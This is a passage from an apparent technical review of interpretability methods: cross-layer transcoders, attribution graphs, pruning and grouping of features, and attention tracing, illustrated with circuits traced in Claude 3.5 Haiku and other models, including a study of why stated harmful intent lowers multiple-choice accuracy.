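where a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features. If the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest links made sense. But the correction also removes a link if the earlier feature always switches the later one off, since such a pair is never active together either. And some tiny virtual weights rise to the top of the list merely because the two features are often active at the same time. This brings back some of the reliance on correlation that the fixed product was supposed to avoid.

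A more ambitious idea is to train CLTs with sparse connections, so that each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones. Training also learns a mask that keeps some connections and sets the rest to zero. Two features are then connected either on every prompt or on none, and connections that serve no purpose should disappear. In an early trial on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, reconstruction improved as more connections were allowed, and many of the remaining connections seemed to make sense, but each feature still had around 100 inputs and most of the dictionary was dead. Feature splitting can add connections, because a feature that depends on the concept "animal" may have to connect to separate features for elephants, lizards and cats. The mask also needs an entry for every pair of features, so it quickly becomes too large to store.

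### Cost and open tools

CLTs need a lot of memory and compute mainly because of their decoder matrices, which hold the features' writing directions. For a model with 16 layers, per-layer transcoders need 16 decoder matrices. A CLT needs 136, because the features at each layer write to that layer and every later one. Draye, Palit and colleagues calculate in *CLT-Forge* (2026) that a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with about 98,000 features per layer would have about 27 billion parameters, compared with roughly one billion in the language model itself.

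Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They estimate that a CLT with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version, trained on three times as much text, would take over 3,800 hours. With the same training compute, they found CLTs better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and comparable on others, because a CLT needs fewer features in total to reach a given quality.

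Only active features contribute to the decoder's output, so much of its computation is unnecessary. Zhuo and colleagues' rule fixes the number of active features per token in advance, which makes it simple to skip the inactive ones. Skipping them and dividing the work better among 128 chips made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

Storage is another obstacle. According to Lindsey and colleagues, storing the activations of every layer of Llama 3.2 1B for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. One reason to store them is to shuffle the tokens before training. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained without shuffling were significantly worse, but the replications found little difference in the final result. Smaller groups may therefore be able to skip shuffling.

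CLT-Forge is an open library that covers the whole process, from storing activations to labelling features and displaying graphs. Draye and colleagues rounded the activations to 8-bit integers and compressed them, which reduced the storage for a 300-million-token run from about 20 terabytes to 4, although the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%. They then trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, in about 17 hours on eight H100s. It explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

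Researchers who don't want to train their own transcoders can use existing ones with the open library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025). Given a language model and a set of trained transcoders, it calculates the links between features on a prompt, displays them as a graph and lets the user test a link by changing a feature's activation. It works for models of up to 14 billion parameters, partly because it loads the decoders from disk only when it needs them. A version runs on the website Neuronpedia, where users had generated over 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 replications.

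The choice between the two kinds of transcoder often depends on which is available for the model being studied. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI lists ready-made CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but only per-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Zhuo and colleagues have since released their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base.

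## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer through the layers

A transcoder's fixed links show how features could affect one another on any text. To explain one answer, researchers need to know which features were active on that prompt and how much each contributed to the output. They draw this as a graph, with features as nodes and contributions as edges. They can build such a graph with ordinary SAEs instead of transcoders.

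### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B choose between singular and plural verbs. They used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". One can measure how much a feature matters by running the model on "The teacher", changing that feature to its value on "The teachers", and seeing how far the preference shifts, but this takes a separate run for every feature.

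Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate all the shifts together. A gradient is the slope, or how fast the preference changes as a feature changes. If the preference rises by 0.2 per unit and the feature goes from 1 to 4, the estimated shift is 0.6. This assumes a constant slope. The estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the slope at ten points between the two values. They then kept the features and connections with the largest average effects over many pairs.

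To test such a circuit, they set every node outside it to that node's average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale from 0 (everything averaged) to 1 (the full model). This score, which they call faithfulness, measures whether the circuit is enough to produce the output, not whether its mechanism has been explained correctly. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When the nodes were neurons, accounting for half the performance took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

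The comparison makes the features look better than they are. Some nodes in a feature circuit are error nodes, each holding what an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place in the model, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance. The test also skipped the first third of the layers, because features there respond to specific words and the test prompts used different ones. For the circuits they interpreted by hand, Marks and colleagues accepted a much lower score to keep the number of nodes manageable. The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit had 223, and both scored 0.21.

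### Rewriting the model for one prompt

SAEs leave the MLPs in place, so the effect of one feature on another still has to be estimated through thousands of neurons. Transcoders replace the MLPs, so effects along direct paths can be calculated as exact sums. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated this on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work out the acronym.

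To build the local replacement model, they first ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its activations. They then replaced each MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction plus an error term, the difference between the real output and the reconstruction. They also fixed the attention patterns, and the numbers each layer divides the stream by to rescale it, at their recorded values.

The local replacement model's activations and logits match the original model's exactly, but only because the error terms make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only on the prompt for which the error terms were calculated.

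Fixing the attention patterns and the rescaling leaves only one kind of nonlinearity, the threshold that each feature applies to its own reading. Everything between one feature's activation and the next feature's reading is multiplication and addition. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the sum over all the direct routes from s to t. A route can stay in one position's residual stream or pass through attention heads. Suppose a feature at "Digital" has an activation of 4 and reaches a later position through one head. If the attention weight is 0.5, and the direction that the head passes on has a dot product of 0.3 with the target's reading direction, the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A route through a second head would add its own amount.

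Edges start at features, prompt tokens or error nodes, and end at features or the logits of likely next tokens. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its activation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

Researchers calculate the edges by running one backward pass through the model for each target, which gives the contributions from all earlier nodes. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features.

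In the graph for "DAG", features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each strengthen features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those letter features strengthen the "DAG" logit and a "say DAG" feature ("say" labels features that promote a particular output). Other features, active inside acronyms generally, also raise the logit. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

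### Influence in a small graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers need a way to find the nodes that matter. An edge shows only a direct contribution, but a feature may act mainly through other features, so the influence score counts both direct and indirect contributions. For each node, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each incoming edge by the sum of those absolute values to get the edge's share. If a "Texas" feature adds 4 to the reading of a "say Austin" feature and an error node subtracts 1, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2.

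Here is an invented graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", with all the error nodes counted as one:

| Target | Shares of its input |
|---|---|
| "Austin" logit | 0.6 from "say Austin", 0.3 from "Texas", 0.1 from error |
| "say Austin" | 0.8 from "Texas", 0.2 from error |
| "Texas" | 0.9 from the token "Dallas", 0.1 from error |

The "Texas" feature reaches the logit directly, with a share of 0.3, and through "say Austin", with 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Its influence is the sum, 0.78. The token "Dallas" acts only through "Texas", so its influence is 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.702. Error enters at all three targets:

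0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.298

For a large graph, a computer does the same with a matrix A that holds the share each target receives from each source. A covers paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on, so the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the small graph, the entry for "Dallas" and the logit is 0 in A, 0.27 in A² and 0.432 in A³, which again gives 0.702. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the calculation weights each by its probability.

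Because the shares use absolute values, a high influence doesn't show whether a node supports the answer or works against it. Researchers have to check the signs of the original edges to find out.

### How much of the graph is error

Every path back from the logit ends at a token or an error node, so the tokens' share, 0.702, and the errors' share, 0.298, add up to 1. The tokens' share is the replacement score. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, and averages these shares weighted by the nodes' influence. The three targets have shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 and weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.78, so the completeness score is 0.87.

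On the previous section's prompt about examiner interviews, the CLT had a much higher replacement score than the per-layer transcoders (0.61 against 0.37) but almost the same completeness (0.80 against 0.78). Most of the gap in replacement scores is probably due to path length, since paths through per-layer transcoders tend to be longer. If a fifth of the input at every step is error, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four.

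Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores don't show that their CLTs are better, because they also depend on the language model, the prompts and how many features are active. Both scores describe the local replacement model, so a CLT that skips steps the original model takes can get a higher replacement score because its paths are shorter.

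Error nodes can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with odd capitals and scrambled letters. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. The CLT's training data probably included little text of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes blocked the important paths in many of the replications too.

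### Pruning

To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

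The scores can be recalculated with the removed nodes counted as error. The table shows the results for another invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers its completeness by 0.17. Ameisen and colleagues chose the 80% threshold by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable.

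An earlier algorithm by Dunefsky and colleagues extended paths one step at a time and kept only a fixed number of the strongest paths of each length. This method can miss a node that acts through many weak paths, whereas the influence score adds them up.

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training transcoders with fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues found it better to combine this with pruning. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

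An attribution graph includes only active features, so it omits some causes even before pruning. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are suppressed when the question is about a familiar person. This suppression is part of why the model answers, but the graph of that answer doesn't include those features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method works if a researcher already suspects what to compare. Otherwise, the researcher has to search tens of millions of inactive features.

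### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of which seem to have the same role. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each for a different capitalisation or context. Only the initial D matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into a single node, called a supernode.

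Feature splitting is one reason for the duplication. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger CLTs tended to be active on fewer.

Grouping features into supernodes takes judgement. A supernode for Michael Jordan included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because its response to Jordan's name was what mattered on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by the directions they write or by their edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They didn't measure how good their groups were, and left readers to judge them. Their simplified published diagrams also leave out features they considered necessary but uninteresting, such as those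 that recognise a maths problem.

### Automatic grouping

Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one or two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini instead. The model described each feature based on text that activates it, then grouped the descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

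They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It chose correctly 81–83% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. But GPT-5 mini had formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test used, while people also consider what a feature does on the prompt. When the test used passages of text instead of feature descriptions, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

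The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Setting that group to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the steps that earlier work had found. The method ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features.

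*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups nodes that have similar connections, instead of using descriptions. For each node, it calculates how much each prompt token contributes to the node and how much the node contributes to each likely next token. It combines the input and output similarities of two nodes with the harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the outputs are opposed, the combined similarity is zero, which keeps a node that promotes "Austin" apart from one that suppresses it, even if both respond to "Texas".

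They tested this on capital-city questions with Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons as nodes. A language model labeled the groups, and other models used each label to predict how the group would behave. Predictions of what activates a group had an average correlation with the real values of 0.77 with automatic labels and 0.78 with human ones. Predictions of a group's effect on the output had an average correlation of 0.81 with automatic labels and 0.65 with human ones. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

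Testing a feature on related prompts can also clarify its role. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature that is most active at "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could simply detect that word. On a handful of similar prompts, it is also active at "the" and "as", usually shortly before "capital", so it seems to promote "capital". Their method groups features by applying fixed rules to such patterns, so a researcher can check why a feature was put in a particular group.

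On the Dallas graph, the method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A human annotation of the same prompt grouped 21 features into five supernodes and scored 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic version scored higher partly because it includes over 20 times as many features.

In the more informative test, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer. They took prompts about 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original city, state and capital, and added the corresponding features from the Dallas graph. Gemma 2 2B switched to Austin in 40 cases when they used their own Dallas supernodes and in 38 when they used the human-made ones. Random features from the same layers never worked, and the features with the highest influence worked at most six times. So the groups contain information beyond the influence scores.

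Over all pairs of states, the switch succeeded 73% of the time, against 0.7% for random features, but on questions about painters it succeeded only 19% of the time. Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of supernodes and strengths for each pair and used the best result, for the random features as well. In three of the four subject areas, the random features weakened the original answer more than the labelled ones did. A drop in an answer's probability when a supernode is suppressed is therefore weak evidence for the supernode's label, and redirecting the model to a particular new answer is a much harder test.

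### Tracing to a probe instead of a token

A graph that starts from the next token can leave out things the model has detected but doesn't output. If a prompt quotes a toxic message from a harassment report and then continues "The platform", the model might predict "removed". A graph for "removed" needn't show how the model detected that the message was toxic.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) start from a linear probe instead. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, here to recognise a concept such as toxicity. Its score is the dot product of the residual stream with a learned direction. A logit is also a dot product with a fixed direction, so the same method can trace either a probe score or a logit.

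For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token, then ablated the features that appeared in only one graph. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph cut the probe's average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Ablating the features found only in the token's graph changed the token every time and left the average score at 102.

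They conclude that detecting a concept and producing a token rely on separate mechanisms. But the two graphs shared some features, and removing these lowered the toxicity score even further, to 37, and changed the next token on 38% of prompts. The separation was weaker for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Removing its own features changed the next token on 25% of prompts in Gemma, and in Llama 3.2 1B it had almost no effect on the probe's score.

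The graphs can also show what a probe has learned. Two features in Gemma's first layer carried most of the toxicity signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong swear words and slurs, so the probe may depend heavily on particular words. That would be worth knowing before using it to monitor a model.

### Weights that hold across prompts

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not its general method for addition. Lindsey and colleagues compare the graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on a single run. Virtual weights might reveal the general method if researchers can filter out interference, which means large weights between features that are never active together.

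The adjusted weight from the previous section, which does this using joint activity, is called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). Suppose a target feature has an activation of 2 on ten tokens and is inactive everywhere else. Three possible sources compare as follows:

| Virtual weight | Source's activation on those ten tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Never active | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3 on five of them | 0.6 |
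| 0.05 | 20 on all of them | 1.0 |

The largest virtual weight drops out and the smallest comes first. A simpler version counts equally every token on which the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to emphasize tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic.

Interference is also less of a problem if researchers study only features active on one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense without any correction. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and from features for adding a number ending in 7 to one ending in 8.

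Virtual weights and TWERA cover only contributions within one token position, not those that attention heads carry between positions.

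## Tracing where attention looks

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed. It shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why an attention head copied from that position rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts, and give two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features at the earlier mention to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that Haiku answered "Sally" because the prompt contains "Sally", but they don't explain why attention went to that word. For this prompt, the newer method was arguably a step backwards, because researchers had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in two-layer models without MLPs. An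 attention head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it.

The other is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph leads back from the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but omits the step that singles out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that are active on correct options. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only guess how they guided attention.

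### Splitting an attention score

A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one fixed matrix to get a query, and the stream at each available position by another to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores for all positions into the attention pattern.

If we write both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

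score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, gⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position, the d's are the directions the features write, and W combines the head's two matrices. As with virtual weights, only the activations depend on the prompt. (Many models also adjust the matrices for position, which this formula leaves out.)

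Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" scores "Sally" as follows, with invented numbers:

| Query side | Key side | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3 |
| Constant offset | First name | 1 × 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

The score is 4. If the only other candidate has a score of 1, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key lowers the score for "Sally" to 1 and the weight to 0.5.

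The pairs in the table explain a score, but the attention weight also depends on the other scores. If the prompt contains another name with a score of 3, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.71 even though nothing in the table changes. The number of pairs is also large, since 100 active features at each position give every head 10,000 pairs for every two positions.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

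Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this formula to extend attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They also had to find out which heads carried each edge, since most of a model's many heads are irrelevant to a given answer.

This is difficult with transcoders, because two connected features can be many layers apart and information can pass through a chain of heads between them. If each layer has ten heads and can also be skipped, there are about 161,000 routes through five layers, not counting stops at different positions. Kamath and colleagues therefore used features of the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time, so they can calculate every head's contribution, which they call its head loading.

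The drawback is that the original MLPs return to the graph, so edges through them are again estimates that may hold for only one prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried learning features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up and error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Names, opposites and correct answers

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to attend to any name, and especially to the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from only the attention-score calculation in the heads with high loadings, around 3–10% of all heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. An ordinary ablation would also have changed the information the heads copy, so this result is more specific evidence that the features guide attention.

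They probably had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

Induction also requires "Sally" to first receive the information that "Aunt" came before it. The heads responsible for this step matched "first name" features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. Several matches can contribute to one attention score. After "Aunt Mary Sue", a second "Aunt Mary" attends to "Sue" both because "Sue" followed "Mary" and because it is an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues didn't study the effect of position, which presumably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

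In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), a limited set of attention heads turned "small" features into "large" ones. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible".

For the World War II question, the pairs supported much of the earlier guess. The heads generally tend to attend to text where "correct answer" features are active, and they do so more strongly when query features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the role of these features by weakening them on 1945 and adding them to another option. They could not trace how Haiku identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

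### Checking a statement

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that, at the colour word, "concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the colour fits and "discordance heads" attend to it when the colour doesn't. The pair of yellow and banana features raises the attention scores of concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads, and the pair of red and banana features does the reverse. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

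On the yellow prompt, they added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one, only on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering, perhaps because a statement has to pass several checks to be accepted but can be rejected for a single mismatch.

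The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The query side had features for numbers spaced five apart, which match a 5 but not a 6. So Haiku can apparently check a sum without computing it first, although a calculation in the error nodes would be easy to miss.

### When a harmful purpose changes the answer

If a user states a harmful purpose before asking a multiple-choice question, Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a wrong option. Purvi Goel and three colleagues at Anthropic studied this "harm pressure" in November 2025, in a collection of results they present as preliminary. They wrote 129 questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly when they were asked alone, but only 48.1% when a harmful purpose came first. Guessing would score about the same, so Haiku was not reliably choosing the wrong option.

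The team tested three explanations:

- **Haiku represents the wrong option as correct.** The "correct answer" feature became weaker under harm pressure, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option. If the feature's label is accurate, this explanation fails for most questions.
- **Attention selects the correct option and a later step reverses the choice.** In that case, the heads that select answers should still favour the correct option. They often attended more to the wrong one.
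- **Refusal features disrupt attention to the correct option.** The pairs of features supported this explanation.

On ordinary conversations, one notable query feature is active when the assistant notices a harmful request and offers an alternative, so the team called it "refuse and redirect". In a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with key features that detect harm was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features, so the interaction strongly reduced attention. The feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature, which means that it did not cancel that feature directly.

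The usual pairs that favour the correct answer were still present, but the harm-related pairs counteracted them. This left the two options with similar scores, and the wrong one often scored slightly higher.

Steering negatively on the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions. Steering only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The evidence would be even stronger if the team had tested new questions, since the feature had stood out on the same 129, and had steered other features equally hard for comparison.

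The evidence for the key side is less clear. Weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the correct answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but required steering at more layers and at earlier ones. Harm detection may involve many features across many layers, so that weakening one isn't enough. Reconstruction errors also interacted with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways the team could not explain.

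The base model, the version before training as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful purpose. Later training therefore led to the behaviour, but the team doesn't know whether it created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new cases. They found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms, where Haiku tends to recommend seeing a doctor, and when users asked for help with fraud.

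### What the same heads do on other text

Labels such as "answer-selecting head" come from a few prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at what heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do across a wide range of text. None of the strongest examples for one answer-selecting head were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped to classify sentiment and to follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case it seemed to find content that earlier layers had marked as relevant and copy it forward. They suspect that this is one general job, but they had examined only a handful of examples and could not define the job precisely enough to test it.

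Another head clearly linked the parts of words that the tokenizer had split, the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and successive line breaks. The pairs of features for years suggested that it should respond to any year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986. The feature pairs convincingly explained individual examples but did not reveal this limit.

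Some induction heads match features instead of exact tokens. In one poem, the last part of "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream" because a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

A fourth head seemed to attend to places and people for no obvious reason. The pattern became clearer when Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. In an ordinary passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The tokens alone would not have revealed the connection, but an earlier head had written Zambia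 features at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Learning features for attention

The methods so far use features from the residual stream. Another approach is to learn features for queries and keys directly. *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a 2024 post, proposes training a pair of transcoders to reproduce the attention pattern, because much of the variation in attention scores makes no difference to the pattern. For instance, if the top score is 4, positions with scores of −5 and −8 both get weights close to zero, so reproducing the difference between them would waste dictionary features.

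In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, applied query and key transcoders to every layer of GPT-2, with separate transcoders for the information that heads copy and for the MLPs. Each query or key feature can write to every head in its layer. For one head, the rebuilt score is

score = (rebuilt query · rebuilt key) / 8

About 10–20 features are active per token in each transcoder, so each head has at most about 400 feature pairs to examine for any two positions. But GPT-2 is small and dates from 2019, so this is weak evidence of how much work the approach would take, or how accurate it would be, on a current model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) avoids training a dictionary.

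Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes along a single direction, as a transcoder feature does. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed it to separate behaviours spread across several of the original heads, as described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They replaced every layer of a two-layer model, using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs, and traced induction through it, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

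Open tools have begun to include attention. Since April 2026, Neuronpedia has let users build graphs with both Lorsa and transcoder nodes (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Selecting a Lorsa node shows the query and key features that explain where it attends. At launch, this worked only for Qwen3-1.7B. Luger and colleagues released the HeadVis interface with a demonstration on all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, but anyone using it on another model must build the software that calculates the data.

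Luger and colleagues doubt that units with a single output direction suit every attention behaviour. A head that copies any word it attends to must write in many directions, so Lorsa would split it into many features even if copying is one operation. The queries and keys of Lorsa's small heads also remain as complex as those of ordinary heads. Lorsa's design assumes that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head and clear from several together.

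## What traced circuits show about how models compute

Most of the detailed circuits published so far come from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a range of its behaviours with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, then tested the resulting graphs by intervening on Haiku itself.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It highlights successful cases, which it calls "undoubtedly a biased sample". Each case shows that a mechanism exists on certain prompts, not how often Haiku uses it. The researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Changes in Haiku's answers are the best evidence, because the intervention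 method guarantees some of the predicted changes in other features.

An automated search for interesting graphs found few. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Gemma 2 2B continuing snippets of Wikipedia, then used GPT-5.4 to pick ten for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one of these, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many features for rivers were active even though the text didn't mention water. When Gemma continued the text further, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

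### A capital city in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" features, so a memorised shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

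Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced answers that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues also took "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model's intermediate representation of the state must affect its answer. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

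Of the findings about Haiku, multi-step recall has the most support from other models. Arora and colleagues found the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 questions about state capitals, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes similar circuits in Gemma 2 2B. But most of this evidence concerns capitals. In Birardi and Paulo's experiments on Gemma, swapping features worked far less often on questions about painters than on questions about states.

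Haiku also used an unstated intermediate step in a medical example. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy which the prompt doesn't name, link the prompt to this answer. Suppressing those features changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder, the other diagnosis represented in the graph. In a less clear-cut heart case, Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Haiku was comparing the possible diagnoses.

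### Adding 36 and 59

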